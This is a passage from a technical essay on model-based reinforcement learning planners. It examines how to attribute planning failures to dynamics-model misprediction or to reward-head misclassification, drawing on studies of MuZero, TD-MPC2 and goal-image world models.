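*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves (Proposition 3) that for every case of model exploitation, one can construct a second reward function that makes the same two policies a case of reward hacking. This might seem to remove the distinction.

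System A predicts diamond for an action that yields glass, and its head labels both materials correctly. Suppose it could instead dig up a small diamond worth 0.5, and that it predicts this outcome correctly. Digging is really worth 0.5 and glassmaking 0, but the model values glassmaking at 1 and so ranks it higher. The proof builds a new reward function from how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real environment, with later visits given less weight. The new reward for each action in each state is the worse policy's weighted count minus the better policy's. It is positive for making glass and having it, and negative for digging and having the small diamond. Under the true transitions, the new reward ranks glassmaking above digging by the sum of the squared differences, which is always positive.

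The constructed reward differs from System A's learned head, which gives real glass a score of 0, while the constructed reward function rewards it. The construction uses the learned dynamics model only to select the two policies, and it works for any two policies with different true returns, even if no component has made an error. Multiplying the true reward by −1 would also work, since this reverses every strict preference. Proposition 3 shows that some reward function would rank the bad policy higher, but this is true of any policy that is worse than another, so it gives no evidence that the planner's head does so.

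The converse is false. In Counterexample 1, the true reward is 1 for the first of two actions, and the proxy reward is 1 for the second. The two rewards therefore give opposite rankings of a policy that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. But no error in the transition model can reverse their ranking under the true reward, because that reward depends only on the action.

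The asymmetry shows that reward functions can express some preferences between policies that a change in transitions can't reproduce. A reward function can favour an action directly, whereas a transition model affects returns only through the states it predicts. This difference in what each component can do doesn't identify which one caused a particular failure. It also matters less for a planner such as DINO-WM, which scores a plan only by the distance between its predicted latent and the goal. A sufficiently wrong dynamics model could rank any plan first by predicting that it reaches the goal.

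Both definitions also assume that one component is exact. In a trained planner, neither is, and it may take both errors to reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose plan X is worth 10, plan Y is worth 8, and misprediction and misclassification each add 1.5 to Y's score. Y then scores 11 and wins. With either error alone, Y would have scored 9.5 and lost, so repairing either component would restore the correct ranking. The error in Y's score still splits exactly into two parts of 1.5, but neither part caused the reversal by itself.

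### Bad search or bad model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, attribute failures by the return they cost. Let J be the real return of the policy that the planner chose, J* the best achievable return, and J° the return that the same planner would have earned if it had searched the true world in place of the learned one. Then

J* − J = (J* − J°) + (J° − J)

The first bracket is the agent deficiency, the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, for example because the search skips some actions. The second is the world-model effect, which can be negative because a wrong model may happen to lead a limited planner to a better action.

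The learned world in this split includes both the learned reward and the learned transitions, and the thought experiment replaces both. Systems A and B therefore get the same diagnosis. Each would avoid the glass if it searched the true world, so the agent deficiency is 0 and the world-model effect is the whole loss. Misprediction and misclassification are both inside the second bracket.

Zhu and colleagues proved that observing the planner's actions can't determine even their coarser split. In their construction, a planner has three actions but examines only the first two, and it takes the first if they tie. The learned model predicts that every action leads to a dead end worth 0, so the planner always takes the first action, which does lead there. The second action would have earned, say, 10 points with probability q and 0 otherwise, and the third would certainly have earned 10. With the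 true model, the planner would have earned 10q on average, so the world-model effect is 10q and the agent deficiency is 10(1 − q). Because the planner never takes the second action, its record is the same for every value of q.

An observer who watches any number of episodes, knows exactly how the planner searches and inspects the learned model still has no information about q. Any estimate x of the agent deficiency is off by at least x if the true figure is 0 and by at least 10 − x if it is 10, so the error is at least 5 in one of these cases. Always guessing 5 gives an error of exactly 5 in both. In general, the worst-case expected error is at least half the lost return, and choosing between the two extremes is no better than a coin toss. Zhu and colleagues also simulated 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in one untried action. Attribution from the existing record was right 50.25 per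 cent of the time, and targeted trials raised this to 100 per cent.

The learned model in the construction is exactly right about the action the planner takes, and all the missing information concerns an action the planner never tries. If engineers can run the planner with the true world, they can measure both brackets. For returns between 0 and 1 and a known optimal policy, Zhu and colleagues' sampling bound implies that 1,000 episodes of each policy are enough to estimate each bracket to within about 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence.

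### An identity with a term for each error

*Dual-Frontier* also contains an exact equation that does separate transition error from reward error. Write r and P for the true reward and the true distribution of next states, and r̂ and P̂ for the learned ones. Let V̂ be the return that the learned model assigns to the rest of the plan, and let PV̂ and P̂V̂ be its averages over the real and the predicted next states. For any policy, with the signs arranged so that overrating is positive,

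imagined return − real return = Σₜ E[(P̂V̂ₜ₊₁ − PV̂ₜ₊₁) + (r̂ − r)]

where E averages over the states and actions that the policy really visits at step t.

The proof adds and subtracts PV̂ at each step, much as the proof of the DeepMDP bound does, but it keeps the exact differences instead of replacing them with upper bounds.

The transition term compares the learned scores of the predicted and real next states, so it measures one-step misprediction. The reward term evaluates the learned reward in the states the policy actually visited, so it measures misclassification if the true reward r represents the intended concept.

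For example, suppose that an action yields diamond half the time and glass otherwise, but the dynamics model predicts diamond with probability 0.9. The head correctly scores diamond 1 but scores glass 0.2 when it should score it 0. The imagined return is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the real return is 0.5. The head's average score over the real outcomes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Misprediction is therefore 0.92 − 0.6 = 0.32, and misclassification is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Testing the head on the imagined outcomes instead would give 0.4 for misprediction and 0.02 for misclassification. The equation uses real outcomes, which makes the two errors easier to measure.

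Unlike the bounds on value error, this equation gives the actual size of each share, but it is harder to apply to a latent planner because V̂ has to be the learned model's own expected return. MuZero and Dreamer instead cut imagined futures short and add an estimate from a value head. This introduces a further error, which Zhu and colleagues account for separately.

The encoder can also contribute to both terms. The latent version of Zhu and colleagues' result is a bound that compares the model's predictions with what follows a whole history of observations. If the encoder gives the same vector to two histories that lead to different outcomes, the discrepancy counts as transition error. If it gives glass and diamond the same vector, the head's unavoidable mistake counts as reward error.

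### What behaviour can't distinguish

Part of the impossibility result carries over to misprediction and misclassification. Systems A and B both make glass when they should make diamond. Misclassification is 0 in system A, whose head is correct, and 1 in system B, which predicts glass and labels it diamond. An observer who sees only the actions and their results must give the same estimate of misclassification for both systems, so the estimate is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

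Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer what people want from what they do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey work in economics and computer science and identify this as an obstacle both fields share. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of how preferences lead to choices.

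Observing the systems in more situations can help tell the two errors apart. If each system is offered a finished diamond and a finished lump of glass, so that there is little left to mispredict, system A will take the diamond, while system B scores both as 1 and may take either. This test assumes that the systems choose whatever scores highest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't justify such an assumption. For any policy and any reward function, some way of planning leads from that reward to that policy. For instance, a planner that maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that minimizes its negative. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since the two are about equally simple. The problem is serious for human subjects, but engineers can read an artificial planner's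 search code and check what it maximizes.

An observer with access to the system's components can also run its encoder and head on the image of what really happened. System A's head outputs 0 for the real glass and system B's outputs 1, so this test separates the two systems without new episodes, provided that someone kept the images. With this access, the observer can therefore attribute the failure of a plan that the system has carried out. Zhu and colleagues' observer already has that access and still can't attribute the loss, because their split depends on what untried actions would have done.

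Attribution is again impossible for untried plans. Suppose a planner passes over an action because its predicted latent scores 0, although the action would have yielded a diamond worth 1. In one world the diamond is ordinary and the head would have scored it as 1, so the whole error is misprediction. In another the diamond has an odd cut, its encoding matches the prediction, and the head would have scored it as 0, so the whole error is misclassification. The planner's networks, predictions and records are identical in both worlds, so any estimate of either share is off by at least half the total error in one of them.

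Overrated plans are easier to diagnose than underrated ones. A planner tends to carry out the plans it overrates and skip those it underrates, and only plans that are carried out produce a real outcome to score.

### The access that each diagnosis needs

In the table, p is the predicted latent, z the realized latent, c the head and C the plan's true merit. Each row adds to the access in the rows above it.

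| Access | What it determines | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and visible results | That the plan failed | Which component was wrong |
| Logged scores c(p) and c(z) | Misprediction, c(p) − c(z), for plans the system carried out | Misclassification, if C isn't obvious from the result; both errors for untried plans |
| Execution of untried plans | Misprediction for plans the system passed over | Misclassification, if C isn't obvious from the result |
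| True labels for the real outcomes | Misclassification, c(z) − C | Both errors for any plan that nobody has run |

The logged scores are meaningful only if the encodings and predicted latents given to the head represent information in the same way. For the labels to be meaningful, they must record the intended concept.

Executing an untried plan once is enough only if its outcome isn't random. Zhu and colleagues give a minimum number of trials for deciding whether an untried action is better or worse than a familiar one that succeeds half the time. If the untried action succeeds either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, a test that is right with 95 per cent probability in either case needs at least 17 trials. If it succeeds either 51 or 49 per cent of the time, the test needs at least 1,657.

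## Measurements of trained MuZero models

MuZero agents trained on simulated games are easy to test because researchers can run any plan in the simulator and record its true reward. In 2023, He and colleagues tested agents this way on three deterministic games. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Lunar Lander, it fires engines to land a spacecraft, and in the Atari game Breakout, it knocks out bricks with a ball. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two games and 20 on Breakout, all without a consistency loss, and saved each agent's networks at several stages of training.

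### Errors in predicted reward

Each test starts from a state that the agent visited and applies the same h actions in the simulator and in the learned model. The value prediction error is

| (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ₋₁) |

where the r's are the true rewards and the u's are the predicted ones. Despite the name, the value head plays no part in it. To evaluate a policy, He and colleagues average the difference over the action sequences that the policy might take and only then drop the sign, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

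The first evaluation was of the behaviour policy, the one the agent follows after searching, over as many steps as the model unrolls in training (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The error in value was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones, so the models were not value equivalent even for the policy that collected their training data. More training may not fix this, because minimizing MuZero's loss doesn't always minimize that error.

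He et al. then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The error was larger for sequences that the behaviour policy was less likely to take. This pattern seemed to become stronger during training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic.

A third test used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander the early models' estimates for later policies were very inaccurate. If a model's estimates don't rank a better policy higher, searching more deeply with that model won't help the agent find the policy. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

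Value heads can have the same problem. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2, the planner for simulated robots, on episodes of a simulated dog running under a much stronger policy. A version of TD-MPC2 trained without planning gave every episode about the same value, which was far too low. A version trained with planning made much smaller errors.

### The policy network as a brake

If two actions have equal visit counts and MuZero's policy network gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, the first gets 50 times the exploration bonus of the second. He et al. replaced these probabilities with equal ones, which they call free search. They also removed the value head, so that any failure would come from the learned model. To score the end of a path, the program continued with random actions inside the model for up to 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

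Free search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much worse than free search with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy network guided the search again, planning with the learned model beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true rules did. It gave no improvement in Breakout.

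The policy network steers the search towards action sequences that the behaviour policy would take, which the model predicts best. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, value prediction errors were smaller on paths simulated with the network's guidance than on paths simulated with equal action probabilities. The network therefore limits model exploitation, since the search is unlikely to choose an overrated plan that it seldom visits. It also makes the search less likely to choose good plans to which the network assigns low probability.

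The random continuations make this a harsh test because they contain many unlikely actions, which the model predicts worst, and in Lunar Lander they run far beyond the 10 steps used in training. But they can't explain the whole failure, because the searches with the true rules used them too. Those searches replaced both the predicted states and the predicted rewards, so the gap between the two kinds of search includes both misprediction and misclassification.

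*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) studied MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Searching before each move at evaluation raised scores by a median of only 7.4 percentage points over acting directly from the policy network. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, gained much from it. Planning mattered more during training. Agents that searched only while training reached 90.3 per cent of the full agent's score, compared with 46.7 per cent for agents trained with one-step lookahead.

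Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points. This result depended on the policy network's guidance, so it does not show that the components were all accurate enough. When Hamrick and colleagues used breadth-first search, which expands every action whether or not the policy network favours it, scores collapsed even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, a search of five steps tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This search did much worse than the policy network alone.

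When the simulator supplied the real next states, there was no misprediction, and the value head was the only learned component still in use. Its errors alone were enough to ruin the search. The policy network therefore limits the harm from both misprediction and value errors, so its success doesn't show which kind of error is larger.

### Whether predictions and encodings share a code

Separating the errors that He and colleagues measured into misprediction and misclassification requires giving the head the encoding of the real outcome instead of the predicted latent. In MuZero, the encoding and the predicted latent can differ greatly. De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, trained agents on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. For a successful run, they plotted the encodings of the real states and the latents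 that the dynamics model predicted from the first state and the same actions. The two curves lay in separate regions of latent space, and this happened repeatedly across experiments.

The predicted latents were still good enough to plan with. In a "blindfold" test, the agents saw the real state only at regular intervals. All of them still solved the task with one observation every 10 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. The distance between predicted and realized latents is therefore a poor measure of MuZero's error, as the theory of value equivalence implies. A consistency loss brought the curves close together, and one agent trained with it still solved the task with one observation every 200 steps, although this test used only one run.

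A decoder can help show what a predicted latent represents. Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero with and without the consistency loss, froze the networks, and fitted a decoder to each version. Both decoders reconstructed the current screen from its encoding, but only the version with the consistency loss gave recognisable screens for predicted latents. Removing that loss also cut the mean score on 26 Atari games from 1.94 to 0.88, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

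A predicted latent may be impossible to decode because the dynamics model lost the information or because it stored the information in a code that the decoder hasn't learned. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) found signs of lost information in the game Chaser. A decoder trained without affecting MuZero recovered the character's precise position at the current step but not five steps ahead. Three additional losses, which trained the model to predict images or encodings, raised MuZero's score on unseen levels of 16 games from 0.50 to between 0.57 and 0.64.

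Decoders can also miss information that the latent contains. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder together with MuZero on Breakout, and the ball was missing from the decoded screens even when they came from fresh encodings. Yet the agent averaged 359 points, which would be hard to do without locating the ball. The ball covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the average pixel error that the decoder was trained to minimize. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, decoded positions from beyond the end of the game were blurry, but the value head's scores for those latents stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end.

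A linear probe is a simple formula fitted to read one fact, such as the ball's position, from a network's internal numbers, without reconstructing a whole image. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used probes on IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learn to simulate Atari games, and recovered object positions and scores in Breakout and Pong. Shifting the internal numbers in the direction a probe had found changed the models' predictions to match, so the models were using this information.

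The same method could help separate the two explanations in MuZero. A researcher would fit one probe to encodings and another to predicted latents, then test both on predicted latents. If only the second probe can locate the ball, the predicted latents represent it in a different code from the encodings. If neither can, the dynamics model has probably lost the information.

### Splitting the reward error

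Write pₖ for the predicted latent after k actions, zₖ for the encoding of the real state at that point, and u(x, a) for the reward that the head predicts for action a in latent state x. The identity for a plan's score then applies to each predicted reward:

u(pₖ, aₖ) − rₖ = [u(pₖ, aₖ) − u(zₖ, aₖ)] + [u(zₖ, aₖ) − rₖ]

The first bracket is misprediction, and the second is misclassification, taking the game's reward as the intended concept.

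He and colleagues already had the simulator states, so they could have computed both brackets just by encoding each state and running the reward head on the result. Their results already isolate misclassification in the first reward, because the plan starts from an encoding and so p₀ = z₀. The near-zero errors at short horizons suggest that the head labels familiar states well. Along the behaviour policy, later states are familiar too, so most of the growth in error probably comes from misprediction. This reasoning doesn't extend to unlikely action sequences, which can lead to states that the agent has rarely seen and the head may mislabel.

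Guei and colleagues measured the first bracket for the value head in agents they trained on 9×9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. They compared the head's value for each unrolled latent with its value for the encoding of the real position. The difference generally grew with the number of unrolled steps, and it was larger for positions from early in training, which the final networks no longer modelled well. In Go, averaging the values along a path of 15 or 30 steps made the difference much smaller, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. MuZero's search uses similar averages. Averaging helped little in Pong, where the errors tended to have the same sign.

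The study doesn't separately measure the second bracket. Its value test doesn't compare the value of an encoding with the true value, and its reward test compares predicted with true rewards, which gives the total error. The study also reports squared errors, and the squares of the two parts don't generally sum to the square of the total. If misprediction is m and misclassification is e, the squared total is m² + e² + 2me. With m = 1 and e = −1, each squared part is 1 but the total is 0. Separating the two errors therefore requires their signed values for each plan.

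Even signed errors would be hard to interpret if MuZero's encoder and dynamics network represent the same state differently. During a search, MuZero applies its heads to an encoder output only at the root and to predicted latents everywhere else. A head that mislabels the encoding of an unfamiliar state may therefore still score the predicted latent for that state correctly.

A possible remedy is to fit a function that translates predicted latents into encodings, using action sequences whose results the model predicts well. But the translator would also correct the dynamics model's consistent mistakes. If the model always places the ball slightly too far left, the translator learns to move it right, and the measurement would not detect this misprediction.

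### Planners with a consistency loss

A consistency loss makes the comparison easier to interpret. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent that learns a similar latent model but normally acts without planning. They gave both agents the same three-step planner, then measured the squared distance between predicted latents and encodings, and the gap between the planner's score and the true return.

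Neither latent error nor score error predicted whether planning would help. On a task where a one-legged robot has to stand, MR.Q's latent error was about a ninth of TD-MPC2's, and its score error was about an eleventh. Yet planning lowered MR.Q's result by 28 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 236.

Overestimation by the value head better predicted whether planning would help. Chang and colleagues compared the head's estimates with the agents' actual returns. Adding planning to MR.Q produced overestimates in nearly every task, and planning helped only in the task where the overestimates were smallest. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its estimates were still much too high in the tasks where planning hurt its performance. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) had already found persistent overestimation in TD-MPC2 on complex locomotion tasks.

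Chang and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch in training. The planner chooses the actions that enter the data, but the value head learns to estimate the returns of a separate policy network. The value head's training targets therefore rely on its own estimates for actions that the data may not contain. The resulting error is in the forecast of later rewards, not in the label of the present state, and it can occur even when the dynamics model predicts correctly.

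To correct the overestimates, Chang and colleagues trained ten value functions and used the lowest estimate. On one group of simulated robots, MR.Q scored 1.46 without planning and 0.67 with it, while the revised agent scored 1.54 with planning. Using two value functions instead of ten lowered that score by 0.63. The improvement supports their diagnosis but doesn't rule out that misprediction contributed. Separately trained value functions tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so taking the lowest estimate also lowers the estimated values of mispredicted latents.

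## Experiments that replace the predicted outcome with the real one

The comparison between the scores of predicted and realized latents is missing for MuZero, but Min and colleagues made it for several planners that aim at a goal image. It is easier to interpret in these planners because their head is a fixed distance formula.

### The matched-candidate test

The experiments used four simulated tasks. In PushT, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In TwoRoom, a dot travels through a doorway to a point in the next room. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves into a given posture, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a block to a target. For each task, Min and colleagues ran LeWorldModel's cross-entropy search from 64 starting states and kept the 300 action sequences from the final round of each search. Each sequence was 25 time steps long. They executed every sequence from its restored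 starting state, including velocities and contacts, and computed two squared distances from the encoded goal g. P = ‖p − g‖² uses the predicted latent p, and E = ‖z − g‖² uses the realized latent z.

They compared each ranking with the ranking by physical error using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. They also compared the average physical error of the 30 best-scoring sequences, because the search fits its next round to those 30. A gain from P to E is a sign of misprediction, and a poor ranking under E is a sign of misclassification. *PhyLatent* (2026) makes the same comparison for three failed runs of Cube.

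Restoring the exact state ensures that only the actions cause differences among the 300 outcomes. It also limits the test to simulators, because nobody can return a real block, arm and camera to exactly the same state 300 times.

For LeWorldModel, the rank correlations with physical error were:

| Task | Predicted latents (P) | Realized latents (E) |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
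| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the encoder and the distance formula order real outcomes almost perfectly, so nearly all the error comes from misprediction. PushT has both misprediction and misclassification. Using realized latents there improves the ranking a great deal, but the correlation is still only 0.631, which leaves many pairs in the wrong order. On TwoRoom, the ranking improves but the best 30 sequences do not clearly improve, and on Cube neither measure improves.

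These differences affect which plans the search keeps. The best 30 sequences by P and the best 30 by E shared between 2.6 and 4.1 sequences, depending on the task, compared with an expected 3 for two random selections. On Reacher, selecting by E instead of P lowered the average joint error of the chosen 30 by 0.067 radians, or almost four degrees.

LeWorldModel's search had selected these 300 sequences for their low predicted distances, so they probably include many plans that its dynamics model overrates. Random sequences might show a smaller gap between P and E. But a planner makes its final choice among sequences like these, so the larger gap is the relevant one.

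*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) gives assumptions under which prediction and encoding affect a ranking separately. Let ε be the largest distance between a predicted and a realized latent, and suppose that the encoder multiplies physical distances from the goal by a factor between μ and L. If plans a and b end at physical distances A and B from the goal, the latent distance for a is at most LA + ε and the latent distance for b is at least μB − ε. The planner is therefore sure to prefer a if μB − LA > 2ε. Perfect prediction makes ε zero, but if L is three times μ, the guarantee still covers only pairs in which b ends more than three times as far from the goal as a.

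A poor ranking under E could come from either the encoder or the head. The encoder may have discarded the block's position, or the latent state may contain the position but a distance computed over all its coordinates may barely reflect it. Both count as misclassification, but a different goal measure could fix only the second.

### Why Cube is uninformative

The Cube result held for every model in the study. Min and colleagues also tested DINO-WM, PreJEPA, DreamerV3 and PLDM. PreJEPA uses the same frozen encoder as DINO-WM, while PLDM learns its encoder from the task's images. Across the five model families, the correlation between E and physical error on Cube was between −0.052 and 0.033.

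In a later set of 256 starts, 155 each had 300 different physical errors, and the correlations for those starts were still close to zero, so ties between equally good outcomes don't explain the low correlations. Better choices were also available in the original set, where the 30 physically best sequences left the block about 1.5 centimetres closer to its target than 30 random ones did.

The physical errors allow a direct split. Let q(P), q(E) and q(best) be the average errors of the 30 sequences chosen by P, by E and by the physical outcome itself. Then

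q(P) − q(best) = [q(P) − q(E)] + [q(E) − q(best)]

On Cube, the first bracket was between -0.08 and 0.08 in the five families, and the second was between 0.32 and 0.43, where one unit is 4 centimetres. Almost all of the loss therefore remained when the planner's score used the real outcome.

Yet LeWorldModel's planner reached the goal in 64 per cent of Cube episodes in the same study. The likely explanation is that the 300 sequences come from the end of the search, after earlier rounds have discarded most of the bad ones. A distance formula can guide the search towards good plans and still fail to rank the similar ones that remain. The result for these 300 sequences is therefore strong evidence of misclassification among the last candidates, but much weaker evidence about the search as a whole.

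### The other model families

For the other four families, using realized latents improved both the ranking and the top 30 in 9 of the 16 family-task combinations. These were all four families on PushT, all but PLDM on TwoRoom, and PreJEPA and DreamerV3 on Reacher. In the remaining seven, including all four on Cube, at least one of the two improvements was too uncertain to count.

The encoder strongly affected how much ranking information survived. On TwoRoom, DINO-WM's correlation rose from 0.117 to 0.707 when real outcomes replaced its predictions, while LeWorldModel's reached only 0.300 on the same task with the same distance formula. When an encoder preserves more ranking information, errors in the dynamics model can therefore destroy more of it.

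Some of the apparent misprediction came from missing input. PLDM's correlation on Reacher was 0.444 under P and 0.737 under E, but the correlation under P rose to 0.718 when Min and colleagues supplied all available earlier frames. A single frame doesn't show how fast the arm is moving, so even an accurate dynamics model could start from the wrong velocity.

DreamerV3 raises a related difficulty. Min and colleagues computed its realized latent by updating its running summary of the past with every real image along the way. The advantage of E therefore reflects both what DreamerV3 infers from those images and the errors of its dynamics model. For the other families, the realized latent encodes the outcome itself.

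All the models scored the same plans, which LeWorldModel's search had proposed. This makes the comparison fair in one respect. But each model's own search would favor plans that its own dynamics model overrates, so the shared set may understate misprediction in the other four families.

### Errors that every candidate shares

Min and colleagues also split the prediction error itself. For one starting state, let p̄ be the average of the predicted latents and z̄ the average of the realized ones. Then

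average of ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + average of ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first term on the right is the common error, a shift that affects every candidate. The second is the difference error, which measures how wrongly the model predicts the differences between candidates.

Suppose latent states are single numbers and the goal is at 0. Plan 1 ends at 0 and plan 2 at 2, but the model predicts 11 and 9. The common error is (10 − 1)² = 81 and the difference error is 4, so the common error is 95 per cent of the total of 85. Removing the common error moves the predictions to 2 and 0, and the planner still prefers plan 2. Correcting the differences instead gives 9 and 11, which are both far from the truth but in the right order.

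Common error can also change a ranking. Removing it changes the gap between the squared distances of plans i and j by 2(p̄ − z̄) · (pᵢ − pⱼ). Their order can't change if the common error is perpendicular to pᵢ − pⱼ, however large the error is, but a modest error aligned with pᵢ − pⱼ may be enough to reverse it.

To find out which part of the error mattered in practice, Min and colleagues used the real outcomes to make each repair on 256 new starts per task. The common part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, repairing the differences gave clearly better rankings and a better top 30 than repairing the common part, even though it left more squared error. The six were PreJEPA on PushT, TwoRoom and Reacher, DINO-WM on Reacher, and DreamerV3 on PushT and TwoRoom. Repairing the common part had no clear advantage for the rankings or the top 30 in any of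 the 16 combinations.

The most extreme case was DINO-WM on Reacher, in the original 64 starts. Repairing the common part removed 92 per cent of the squared error but raised the rank correlation only from 0.633 to 0.635. Repairing the differences removed the other 8 per cent and raised the correlation to 0.836. The repair of the differences used the true deviation of each of the 300 outcomes, while the common repair used a single average, so these results don't show that the differences are easier to learn.

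That 0.836 is also higher than the 0.700 that DINO-WM achieved with fully realized latents, so leaving the common error in place apparently helped. The same happened for PLDM and PreJEPA on Reacher and, at lower correlations, for all four models on Cube. These are averages that were not separately tested for significance, but they suggest that misprediction can partly cancel misclassification, as it did for the diamond with the odd cut. When it does, perfect prediction removes that benefit, so the score E is not an upper limit on how well the planner can choose.

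Most of the harm from errors in the predicted differences came from their pattern, or direction, rather than their overall size. Min and colleagues compared a repair that restored the true pattern but kept the predicted size with one that restored only the true size. Restoring the pattern gave better rankings and a better top 30 in all 12 combinations outside Cube.

Ordinary training can make this problem harder to see. If g is the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, the relative squared error is 1 + g² − 2gc. With c = 0.3, predicted differences of the correct size have an error of 1.4, and shrinking them to 0.3 of that size lowers the error to 0.91 without changing their direction. On PushT, 500 further training updates reduced the predicted differences from 0.71 to 0.25 of their true size in imagined sequences of 100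 time steps, without clearly improving their direction.

A separate experiment with LeWorldModel gave the opposite result about which part to repair. It executed the average of the 30 best action sequences, as the real planner does. On PushT and Reacher, repairing the common part led to a lower physical error than repairing the differences. The other two tasks gave no clear result. Repairing the common part had also looked better on PushT and Reacher when the sequences were judged one by one, so executing the average didn't create the advantage. The experiments differ in models, starts and methods of evaluation, so they don't give a general rule about which part of the prediction to improve.

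### Whether better predictions improve control

All these repairs require knowledge of the future. To see what training alone could do, Min and colleagues froze LeWorldModel's encoder and retrained its dynamics model with six objectives. They used each objective on four tasks with three random seeds, for a total of 72 runs. They ran the full planner with three of the objectives.

One new objective, which trained the model on the true change from each step to the next, reduced the difference error on Reacher by 8.4 per cent, but the planner's success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to +3.5). Two new objectives reached this test, and when each was compared with plain squared-error training of the same length, the interval for the difference in success rate included zero on every task. The intervals are too wide to rule out a useful gain, and an 8 per cent reduction in error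 is small next to the complete repairs in the matched-candidate test. No one has yet used those repairs to build a planner that reliably succeeds more often.

LeWorldModel's original training shows a similar lag. Over ten passes through the PushT data, its relative prediction error fell by 82 per cent. The rank correlation rose from 0.056 to 0.188 for predicted latents and from 0.595 to 0.631 for realized latents. Most of the gap between the two correlations remained despite the large fall in training loss, although this comparison rests on only one training run.

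Prediction error can fall almost to zero while planning fails. When Min and colleagues removed the loss term that prevents LeWorldModel's latent states from collapsing, the squared error fell to about two millionths, and the success rate on PushT fell from 92 to 2 per cent.

### Testing one physical variable at a time

A distance from a goal image combines everything that the encoder represents. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, instead tested single variables, such as the torso speed of Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Vakalis fitted a linear probe to encodings of real states and kept it fixed through three checks. The probe first had to recover the variable from new encodings. It also had to detect, from encodings of real outcomes, how different actions changed the variable. Vakalis applied the probe to the outcomes that the model predicted for the same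 actions only if it passed the first two checks.

The results use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than assuming that the actions have no effect. For three LeWorldModel checkpoints on Cheetah, the probe read the current speed with an R² of about 0.6. Its R² for the effects of actions was between 0.13 and 0.20 when it used real outcomes five steps later, and between −6.3 and −3.4 when it used imagined outcomes, which is much worse than assuming no effect.

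The same probe reads both outcomes, so the drop measures misprediction. The overall predicted change in the latent state was in nearly the right direction (cosine 0.85 to 0.89). But the part of the change that the probe reads was almost perpendicular to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, which a general measure of latent error would have missed.

The failure was milder elsewhere. Five PreJEPA models had R² values near 0 for imagined effects on Cheetah, against 0.39 for real ones. In Finger Spin, where a simulated finger spins an object, LeWorldModel scored below zero in one of three training runs and above it in the other two. All 11 models in these tests had larger errors on imagined outcomes than on real ones, so they all mispredicted to some degree, but how badly depended on the model, the task and the training run.

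In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam applied a fixed probe to a recurrent model in a driving simulator. The probe's AUC for detecting obstacles was 0.85 on states that included current observations and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was one training run, and the drop shows a loss of information only if predicted latents represent obstacles in the same way as observed ones.

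The result can also depend on which realized latent the experiment uses. DreamerV3's encoder outputs a probability distribution and then draws a sample from it. Vakalis could read the test variable from the distribution at all four training stages, but could not read it from the sample at any of them. A researcher who used only the sample might wrongly conclude that the encoder had never captured the variable.

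Accurate reward predictions don't rule out these errors. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, Vakalis found a rank correlation of −0.90 between the real return and the error in predicted physical variables, while the error in predicted rewards stayed small and nearly constant. The largest model had almost the best reward predictions, the worst physical predictions and a very poor return. These results show that a check of the reward head's accuracy may miss a serious failure, though five models from one training recipe can't establish a general rule.

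### Errors that reach the decision

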